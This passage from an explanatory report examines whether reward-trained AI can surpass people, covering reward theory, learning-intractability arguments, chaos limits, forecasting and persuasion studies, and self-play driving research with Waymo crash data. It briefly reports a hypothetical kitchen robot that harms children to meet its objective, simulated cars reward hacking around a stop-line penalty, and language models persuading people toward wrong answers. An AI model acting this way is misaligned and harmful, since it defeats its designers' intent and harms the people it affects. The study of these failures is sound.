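A different formula, which sets the reward to the lower of the two scores, solves this case by giving the balanced route 4 and the others 0. The reward is still one number, but it is harder to learn from because the system can't compute the lower of two totals until the trip is over. Vamplew and colleagues also point to goals with a strict order of priority, such as "never trade any safety for any amount of comfort", which no single number can represent in general. In practice, a large weight is often close enough. For example, if comfort runs from 0 to 100 in whole points, making each unit of safety worth 101 gives the right order every time.

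*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes a more exact result, proved by Bowling and colleagues in 2023. A reward of the standard kind can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how delay changes what an outcome is worth. One of the classic axioms, completeness, requires that for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who thinks that justice and happiness can't be measured on the same scale violates it. Another, independence, requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. People who care especially about avoiding the worst case can violate independence.

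These results limit which goals a reward can express, but leave open how well a system can pursue the goals that a reward can express. Chess, avoiding crashes and proving theorems fit the five axioms well enough. Evolution is a counterexample to the strongest reading of the objection, because selection for one objective produced animals with several drives. Vamplew and colleagues stress that these drives are separate (pain requires immediate action, for example, while hunger can wait for days), but they agree that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness.

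Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes another of the original examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The hypothesis predicts that the robot will learn to recognise dirty utensils and to persuade small children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children to keep the kitchen clean forever. Someone has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, because it can't be allowed to learn by trial and error that killing is wrong.

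The murderous robot would be extremely good at its objective, but that may not be the skill people wanted. The example is therefore evidence of a control problem rather than a limit on skill. Glukhov also makes a more practical point about learning. A robot that had to discover what a spotless glass is, with a person inspecting its attempts, would break many glasses first. Giving it examples of good work would speed this up, but the training would then draw on human intelligence. Today's language models are trained this way, since they imitate people before any reward is involved.

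Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that nobody could write down a complete objective for an open-ended environment, because the relevant considerations interact and their combinations multiply too fast. He imagines a shopper with 24 criteria for choosing a product. Even with only two levels per criterion, there would be about 17 million combinations to rank. But people make such choices every day without a complete objective, so the difficulty doesn't limit learning systems to human-level performance. Heylighen allows that programs may come to make better decisions than people, provided that people don't try to program values in explicitly and instead let the system learn them from examples.

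### What "no free lunch" rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning holds that if every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. This can look like a proof that no general learner is possible, but the result depends on that assumption.

Suppose a box has three switches and a lamp, and a hidden rule determines which of the eight switch settings turn the lamp on. A learner sees the result for six settings and has to guess the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, because the lamp could be on or off for each unseen setting. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right under one of these rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, it gets one of the two right, the same as a coin flip, so a method that looks for simple patterns does no better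 than one that looks for absurd ones.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats guessing without assuming anything about the world, but not one that beats people at every task they care about, because those tasks aren't a random sample of all possible patterns. Nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, heavy objects fall, and a road that was there yesterday is usually there today. The theorem also applies to human brains, so if it prevented machines from learning to drive, it would have prevented people too.

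A method's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it brings to its data, and good assumptions can greatly improve how well it learns. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, learn well from photographs because such patterns can appear anywhere in a photograph. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that some good model exists for any particular computable pattern, even though no model is best for all of them. People may never find the right bias for some human skill, but no theorem shows that they won't.

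The no-free-lunch theorem is a reason to doubt that one system could be best at everything. A bias that helps a system learn from photographs will hurt it on some other kind of data. How much this matters depends on how much the useful tasks have in common, which is an empirical question that can't be settled from the theorem alone.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, raise a stronger challenge in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, and hence that a program with human-like behaviour could exist. But they set out to prove that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. Of the three claims at the start of this report, they accept that such a program is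 possible but deny that any method can reach it.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, all free of errors. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example is a pair: a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, and something $b$ that a person does in it. The pairs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. For each situation, $B_s$ is the set of human-like behaviours, and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours. She has to produce a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

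$$p_A - p_{\text{guess}} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p_A$ is the chance that the program responds to a randomly drawn situation in a human-like way, and $p_{\text{guess}}$ is the chance that a random guess would, which is the size of $B_s$ divided by the size of $B$. She has to beat guessing by a margin of $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

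This is a very low standard. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and $d = 2$, the required margin is 0.01 percentage points, so a program that succeeded 1.01% of the time would meet it.

According to the theorem, no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. For $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, while one that takes $2^n$ needs more than $10^{30}$.

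The proof works by contradiction and uses a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem gives a source of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either a short, fast program labels every example correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to decide which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, for a proof that this task is intractable.

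Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always met her low bar. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by feeding it the labelled examples as if the labels were human behaviour, and testing the program it produced on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, the method will produce one that beats chance, and if none exists, no program it produces will do so. Repeating this enough times would solve the problem quickly and reliably. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no quick solution, so no such method exists.

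Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that careful testing will show that systems which look human-like are wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that dividing the mind into parts and learning each one separately can't help, because a tractable way to learn the parts and join them would be a tractable way to learn the whole.

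Guerzhoy found the weak point in the step where the labelled examples stand in for human behaviour. The proof requires a learning method to work on every distribution that a computer could generate quickly, including ones that look like nothing a person has ever done, although a method that learns from human behaviour needs to work only on human behaviour. Some of those distributions are impossible to learn. For instance, if each label comes from a cryptographic scrambling function, the examples look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the function. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known in some form since the 1980s.

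He points out that nothing in the mathematics describes people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and the proof still works. It would then show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, though they have done so since 2012. The same argument would show that they can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

In protein folding, too, a system can do well on the cases found in nature without being able to solve the general problem. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* explains AlphaFold's success by pointing out that evolution kept only the proteins that fold reliably, "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". Human behaviour could also be a tractable special case, since it comes from brains that are limited in size and had to learn most of what they know.

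The theorem's defenders could try to show that human behaviour contains some of the hard cases. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including the steps of a cipher, so records of what they do may include patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy finds this far from obvious. If the records include the intermediate steps on paper, the pattern may become easy to learn. If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key, the task is impossible for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. He claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

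Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about people. One smaller conclusion of the original paper still holds. The fact that a program could exist doesn't mean anyone can find it, so people who call human-level AI inevitable need to argue that someone can. Even a repaired theorem would leave much of the question about superhuman skill open, because Dr. Ingenia's goal is to behave as people do, and a Go program with that goal would play worse than one that aims only to win.

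The theorem also rests on an unproved assumption, as nearly all results of this type do. Hirahara showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method, but no one has proved it; this is the P versus NP question. Because Hirahara's proof uses randomness and the learner may too, the theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that some problems in NP have no fast method even for a computer that can flip coins and make occasional mistakes.

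In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially in $n$. The new methods, including one that Anthropic published the same month, take less than exponential time, but nobody has shown that the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A method that took $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis but would still be slower than polynomial time, and with a million variables it would need about $2^{50{,}000}$ steps.

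The refutation therefore doesn't undermine the intractability theorem, which needs only the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Under that assumption, NP-hardness implies that the running time eventually outgrows every fixed power of $n$, but not how soon or by how much. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual basis for estimating that growth, so calling the running time "astronomical" at realistic sizes now needs a separate argument. None of this affects Guerzhoy's reply, which would hold even if P and NP were proved different.

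### How much room there is above people

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two reasons why a machine might not be much better than people at a task that can be learned. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well, however intelligent they are. The extreme case of a hard task is predicting the result of a fair coin flip before the toss, where a child and a superintelligence would both be right half the time.

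Chaos can put a low ceiling on how well any system can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially into large errors in predicting the future. Weather forecasts are good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations are less accurate than predicting the usual weather for that time of year.

AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, works this out for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with radius $R = 2$ cm, stand at the corners of a triangle with gaps of $L = 5$ cm between them. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing among them for as long as possible. The ball moves without friction and bounces off each disk at the angle at which it arrived.

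Compare two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $db$ apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different places. If $\theta$ is the angle of the surface at the point of impact, measured from the line through the disk's centre, then $b = R\sin\theta$, where $b$ is how far off-centre the ball is. The two points of impact therefore differ in angle by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$. A bounce turns the ball through $2\theta$, so the two balls leave in directions that differ by $2\,d\theta$. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

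$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

The uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and after $N$ bounces it is at least $5^N$ times as large as at the start. An atom is about $10^{-10}$ m wide, and no one can place a ball more precisely than that without running into quantum mechanics. After 12 bounces,

$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10}\text{ m} \approx 0.024\text{ m} = 2.4\text{ cm}$$

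This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other could miss it. No amount of intelligence changes this, because the player lacks information about the ball's position rather than skill at calculating.

The same formula shows that making the launcher a thousand times more accurate adds only four or five bounces to the number that can be predicted. A launcher accurate to a millimetre allows prediction for 2 bounces, one accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre for 7, and one accurate to the width of an atom for 12. But 12 is still six times as many as 2, so even here a machine with better instruments could be far ahead of a person before it reached the limit.

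Real pinball players also differ greatly in skill, which would be odd if the ball were simply unpredictable. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a high-scoring ramp, and get it back where they can catch it again. They avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. A limit on prediction therefore limits performance only if the player can't arrange to need fewer predictions. Frequent correction can also get around the limit, since a player who could nudge the ball after each bounce would only need to predict one bounce ahead. Drivers do something similar when they steer through gusts of wind that no one could have forecast.

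The statistics of events may be predictable even when the individual events are not. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next March, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in March, and farmers and insurers use such figures. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, though it couldn't recover information that chaos has destroyed. They suspect that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable because of chaos, which would make people harder to manipulate. They consider this likely but unproven, because nobody knows whether chaos in single neurons affects what a whole brain does.

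The existence of a ceiling doesn't show that people are near it, as Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* To show where people might fall short, he cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether their experts perform well. Weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges did, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts did not.

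The difference seems to lie largely in feedback. A weather forecaster makes the same type of prediction every day and finds out the next day whether it was right. A parole officer may wait years to learn how one decision turned out, and never learns what would have happened if the people kept in prison had been released. A profession may therefore have a poor record because its subject is unpredictable, or because its members never had a proper chance to learn. A machine could do much better only in the second case, and it would need better feedback than the professionals had. It could get some from old records, by studying a million past cases where a person sees a few thousand.

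### Two test cases: forecasting and persuasion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this general doubt about headroom into a prediction that could fail. They argued that in few real-world tasks do human limits matter so much that AI can race past people as it did in chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. (The essay is better known for its argument that society adopts new technology slowly, which is a separate matter.)

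Forecasters are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

This score makes the ceiling visible. If an event really has a 70% chance, given everything that anyone could know, then a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores on average

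$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% gets an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, gets 0.21. The scores are close because most of each comes from luck that neither forecaster can remove. A small lead in Brier scores can therefore hide a real difference in skill, and it takes many questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

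ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models' and people's predictions of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answer. In October 2025 the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The models had been improving steadily, and the institute's straight-line projection was that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

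Those figures fit the prediction but are only weak support for it, because they are over a year old and models have improved greatly since then. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform human forecasters, so a model that matched them would not refute the prediction. A model would clearly refute it by consistently getting much lower (better) scores than the best human teams, particularly on political questions, since ForecastBench also covers things like economic statistics. If models instead levelled off close to the superforecasters, that would suggest a limit on how predictable the events themselves are. Either result would be informative, because nobody knows in advance how much of a Brier score of 0.081 is due to bad luck and how much to bad judgement.

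There is already evidence against the prediction about persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take an online quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, and quiz takers earned more for being right. Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for about 8 percentage points more often with the model than with a human. The model was also better than the humans at persuading people to choose wrong answers, which reduced those people's earnings.

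This comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor said would not happen, but their prediction was about trained people, and these human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no special training. The quiz takers also believed a false statement on a subject they knew little about, with little money at stake, rather than knowingly acting against their interest. Talking someone out of their savings is harder, because people have more reason to be suspicious and more time to ask a friend.

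Salvi and colleagues found a narrower advantage in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate social and political questions online against either a person or GPT-4. GPT-4 changed minds more effectively than the human opponents when it had basic facts about the person it was debating, such as age, education and politics, and about as well as they did without those facts. Here too the human opponents were ordinary participants. A contest against experienced salespeople or campaigners, in which the person being persuaded had something real to lose, would test the prediction much more directly.

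## Driving: a task whose results can be counted

Driving is easier to judge than forecasting or persuasion because people can count crashes and miles, and governments have done so for human drivers for decades. But it is harder to practise, because a car can't learn by crashing on real streets. Developers therefore train driving policies on recordings of human drivers or in simulators, and what the policies learn there has to carry over to real traffic.

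### Turning driving into a reward

Before a car can learn by reinforcement learning, someone has to decide how bad a crash is compared with a late arrival. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used a simple reward: 1 point for reaching the destination, minus 0.75 for a collision and minus 0.75 for leaving the road. After a day of training on one graphics processor (GPU), the simulated cars reached their destinations 99.8% of the time in new scenes, and about 0.44% of them collided with something. Each scene lasted only nine seconds, so this is roughly one collision for every half hour of driving.

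This reward also leaves out most of what people mean by good driving. A car could reverse to its destination on the wrong side of the road and still receive the full reward. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine terms in the reward for Gigaflow, a system that Apple researchers built.

| Term | What it does | What it leaves out |
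|---|---|---|
| Goal | rewards reaching waypoints and the destination | how the car got there |
| Collision | penalises hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, more at high speed | near misses, and forcing others to brake |
| Off-road | penalises leaving the road | the rare case where the verge is the safest place |
| Comfort | penalises harsh acceleration, braking and steering | whether the harsh braking was necessary |
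| Lane | rewards driving centred in the lane and in the right direction | good reasons to cross the line, such as a parked van |
| Speed | rewards moving forward | whether the speed suits the conditions |
| Reversing | penalises driving backwards | cases where backing up is the safest way out |
| Stop line | penalises crossing the line at a red light | giving way where there is no light |
| Time | takes off a little for each moment spent moving | whether anyone is in a hurry |

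The weights matter as much as the terms. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Their cars earn 0.25 for each waypoint, and a collision at a speed of $v$ metres per second costs

$$C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

where $C$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and with $C = 1$, a collision costs 2 points, as much as eight waypoints. With $C = 0.1$ it costs only 0.2, so a car would come out ahead by hitting another one if that got it to a waypoint it would otherwise miss. Both teams use such low weights on purpose for some of the simulated drivers, so that the others learn to cope with reckless traffic. They choose more cautious weights when they test the policy.

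Another problem is that later rewards usually count for less, so a long wait can reduce a car's reward by more than the penalty for running a red light. Suppose each step lasts 0.3 seconds, each step of delay takes 1% off a reward, and a car at a red light will earn 1 point for getting past it. A 10-second wait reduces the value of that point to about 0.72, and a 60-second wait reduces it to about 0.13. If the penalty for running the light is 0.5, the car scores higher by waiting at the short light and running the long one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by keeping every red light in training to 10 seconds or less. Cars with a high penalty for running lights then never gained by running one, and they still waited at longer lights in tests.

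### Learning from people or from copies

Developers can avoid writing a reward by training the car to copy recordings of human drivers, and most have done so. But the recordings contain little of what the car most needs to learn. *DriveZero*, a 2026 report from the carmaker Xiaomi, notes that each recording shows only one of several acceptable choices and seldom shows a driver recovering from a mistake. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, it has few examples of how to get back, so it may drift further, into situations the recordings cover even less. Adding more recordings helps only slowly. In *TerraZero*, a paper from the self-driving software company Applied Intuition, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) note that most recorded miles are routine and that dangerous merges and near misses with pedestrians are rare.

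In self-play, the driving policy trains on the results of its own mistakes. Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and one policy controlled them all. A full training run used no recordings of human driving and covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. The run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km.

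A road full of identical careful drivers would be poor preparation for real traffic, even though a copy of the program is a good opponent in Go. The Apple team therefore gave each simulated driver its own random reward weights, which the others couldn't see. Some drove cautiously, some ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked for no reason. Most simulated driving was still uneventful, so the training procedure discarded the steps that had gone almost exactly as the system predicted, which were about 80% of the total.

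Some skills appeared only after a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion, they all succeeded every time.

The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. On Waymax, which uses recordings of real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged that only five were both the policy's fault and avoidable. In nearly all the rest, another simulated car drove into the policy's car or the scene started with a collision already under way.

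In a longer test, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km between crashes reported to the police. These figures don't show that the policy is three or four times safer than a person. For this test, the researchers reduced the random errors in the cars' movements and set every driver to put safety first, so the policy was sharing the road with careful copies of itself. It also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, while a real car has to work them out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their results don't yet support claims about real roads.

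*Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensor could supply the information that such policies use. Researchers have started to work on this. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that take simulated images as input. Xiaomi's team first trained a policy that was given the exact position of everything, then trained a second system to reproduce its driving from camera images alone.

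A version of the Xiaomi system scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades short driving plans, against 94.8 for the human driver in the recordings. But the human scored 100 for both avoiding collisions and staying on drivable ground, while the system scored 99.2 and 99.4. The system scored higher overall because it made more progress along the route, 92.5 against 87.5. Someone who cared more about collisions than progress would prefer the human's driving. The system also chooses among 64 possible plans using a component that learned to predict the benchmark's scores, which helps on the benchmark whether or not it improves the driving.

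### What self-taught drivers get wrong

Sisask and colleagues trained their policies on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to run a real car. Their models were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and did much worse, scoring about 30 out of 100 on one set of routes in the driving simulator CARLA, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The researchers then watched recordings of the failures to find out why.

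Of 110 examined cases in which one model broke CARLA's red-light rule, about 84% came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and around the end of the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on the objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Gigaflow ran very few red lights with what seems to be a similar penalty, and it is unclear why.

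The cars also drove past stop signs without stopping, but their reward included no rule for stopping at them. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated them all as give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the car had no other vehicle to wait for. In another 24%, it did stop for traffic, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

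More worryingly, the wrong car often gave way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, when the car on the side road should have. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed what happened in only one scene. Two copies of the same policy can avoid collisions without following the rule because they have practised with each other. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait and may not brake in time.

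In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain why self-play can produce this kind of behaviour. A winning strategy in Go doesn't depend on what the opponent expects, but driving depends on shared conventions, and more than one can work. Keeping left, for example, is as safe as keeping right if everyone does the same. Self-play can therefore settle on habits that work very well among copies of the same system but badly with people.

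Their remedy uses a small amount of human driving. They first train a model to copy the human drivers, then run self-play with an extra penalty for choosing differently from the copy:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $\tau$ is the copy's probability for each possible action, $\pi$ is the policy's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the reward is 1 point for arriving and minus 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 scenes with recorded human traffic.

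| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Cars trained by self-play with half an hour of human driving data caused fewer than half as many collisions as cars trained to imitate 52 days of it. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph also fell, from 23% to 2%. This was partly because the cars drove less hastily, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38. But they left the road more often, and in the 200 hardest scenes their at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The human drivers in the test were recordings that couldn't react to the cars, so the test shows that the cars can fit in around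 people's movements, but not how people would respond to them.

Wu and colleagues get good results without using any human driving. They penalise more kinds of rule-breaking and fill the simulated roads with construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Their policy ranked first on two benchmarks and learned to drive on the left where the map required it. This approach still depends on human knowledge, which enters through the rules and scenes that the designers write. However, the designers can include only rules they can define. Sisask and colleagues, for example, haven't found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a line, although most drivers would recognise it.

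### Waymo's record on real streets

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service with no one in the driver's seat in several American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that cause a serious injury or a death, the human rate is 0.21 per million miles, so the expected number is

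$$0.21 \times 271.3 \approx 57$$

Waymo's figure of 95% fewer such crashes means its cars had about three. The percentages for each city imply two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

Three is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or six. If the human rate is exactly right, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of between about 85% and 99%. The figures for less serious crashes are more precise because there were more of them. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes that caused any injury, compared with more than 1,000 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 82%.

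The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that average drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but federal rules require it to report the crashes, and it publishes the data for others to check. Its method comes from peer-reviewed work by company researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered the first 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues already found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

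The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted every crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 200 for human drivers.

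| Area | IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All areas | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

The two sets of figures differ mainly because IIHS includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, IIHS finds 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The Austin figure comes from a small sample. The difference in San Francisco is larger and harder to explain. One possible reason is that Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and denser areas tend to have more crashes.

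The IIHS comparison may be somewhat unfair to Waymo. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, including some that a reasonable person would report, while companies have strong legal reasons to report theirs. But the good results come from only one company. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

### Is that superhuman?

Waymo compares its cars with the average for all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. If careful drivers had half as many crashes as the average, Waymo's 3 serious crashes would compare with about 28, still a reduction of about 90%. The 64 crashes in the IIHS study would compare with about 100, a reduction of only 36%. If careful drivers had a third as many crashes as the average, Waymo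 would have almost no advantage on the IIHS measure.

Crash counts can't show whether Waymo's cars are better than the best human drivers. At 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, an average driver has one every 4.8 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers only 720,000 miles, so about 86% of average drivers would never have such a crash. A record with no serious crashes is therefore weak evidence that a person is an excellent driver rather than a lucky one. To show that a system had reached the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, better than every human, researchers would need some other test, such as putting people and machines through the same emergencies in a simulator.

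Morris and colleagues also wanted the human in the comparison to have modern driver-assistance technology. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that comes fairly close. It compares Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with claims for recent cars, which tend to have better safety features. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the drivers of these cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so driving a newer car explains little of Waymo's advantage.

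The claim is also limited to certain roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. The human figures come from the same cities and types of road, so this doesn't bias the result, but the comparison doesn't show how the cars would perform on a snowy mountain pass. Most experienced drivers can manage roads that Waymo's cars have never driven on.

Deaths are still too rare to compare separately. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to do so, and it counts them together with serious injuries. If average drivers would have had three fatal crashes over some distance, a system that was no safer would still have none about 5% of the time. Having no fatal crashes is therefore weak evidence that a system is safer until the expected number passes about three, and a system that has had any must drive farther to provide the same evidence.

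In unusual situations, the cars can request information from remote staff, and the crash figures don't separate the miles on which this happened. Each car also has one fewer person who could get hurt, because there is no driver. This probably doesn't explain much of the drop in injuries, since crashes that set off an airbag, which don't depend on who is in the car, also fell by 82%.

Waymo's service is therefore superhuman in a limited sense. It has fewer crashes per mile than the average driver on the city streets where it operates. For serious crashes, the gap is so large that it would probably remain if Waymo were compared with careful drivers.

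Waymo's safety figures don't show whether training towards an objective produced this result. They describe a whole service, including its sensors, software and remote staff. They don't show how much of the software Waymo trained on data, or whether that training copied people, maximised a reward or did both. The record is therefore strong evidence that a machine can drive more safely than the average person, but weak evidence that reward maximisation is enough to produce one that does. Gigaflow's training method is public, but the driving took place only in simulation. Xiaomi says it uses self-play to train the policy it deploys in the real world, so crash rates per mile for such cars would be much more direct evidence.

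## Writing: a task whose objective is someone's judgement

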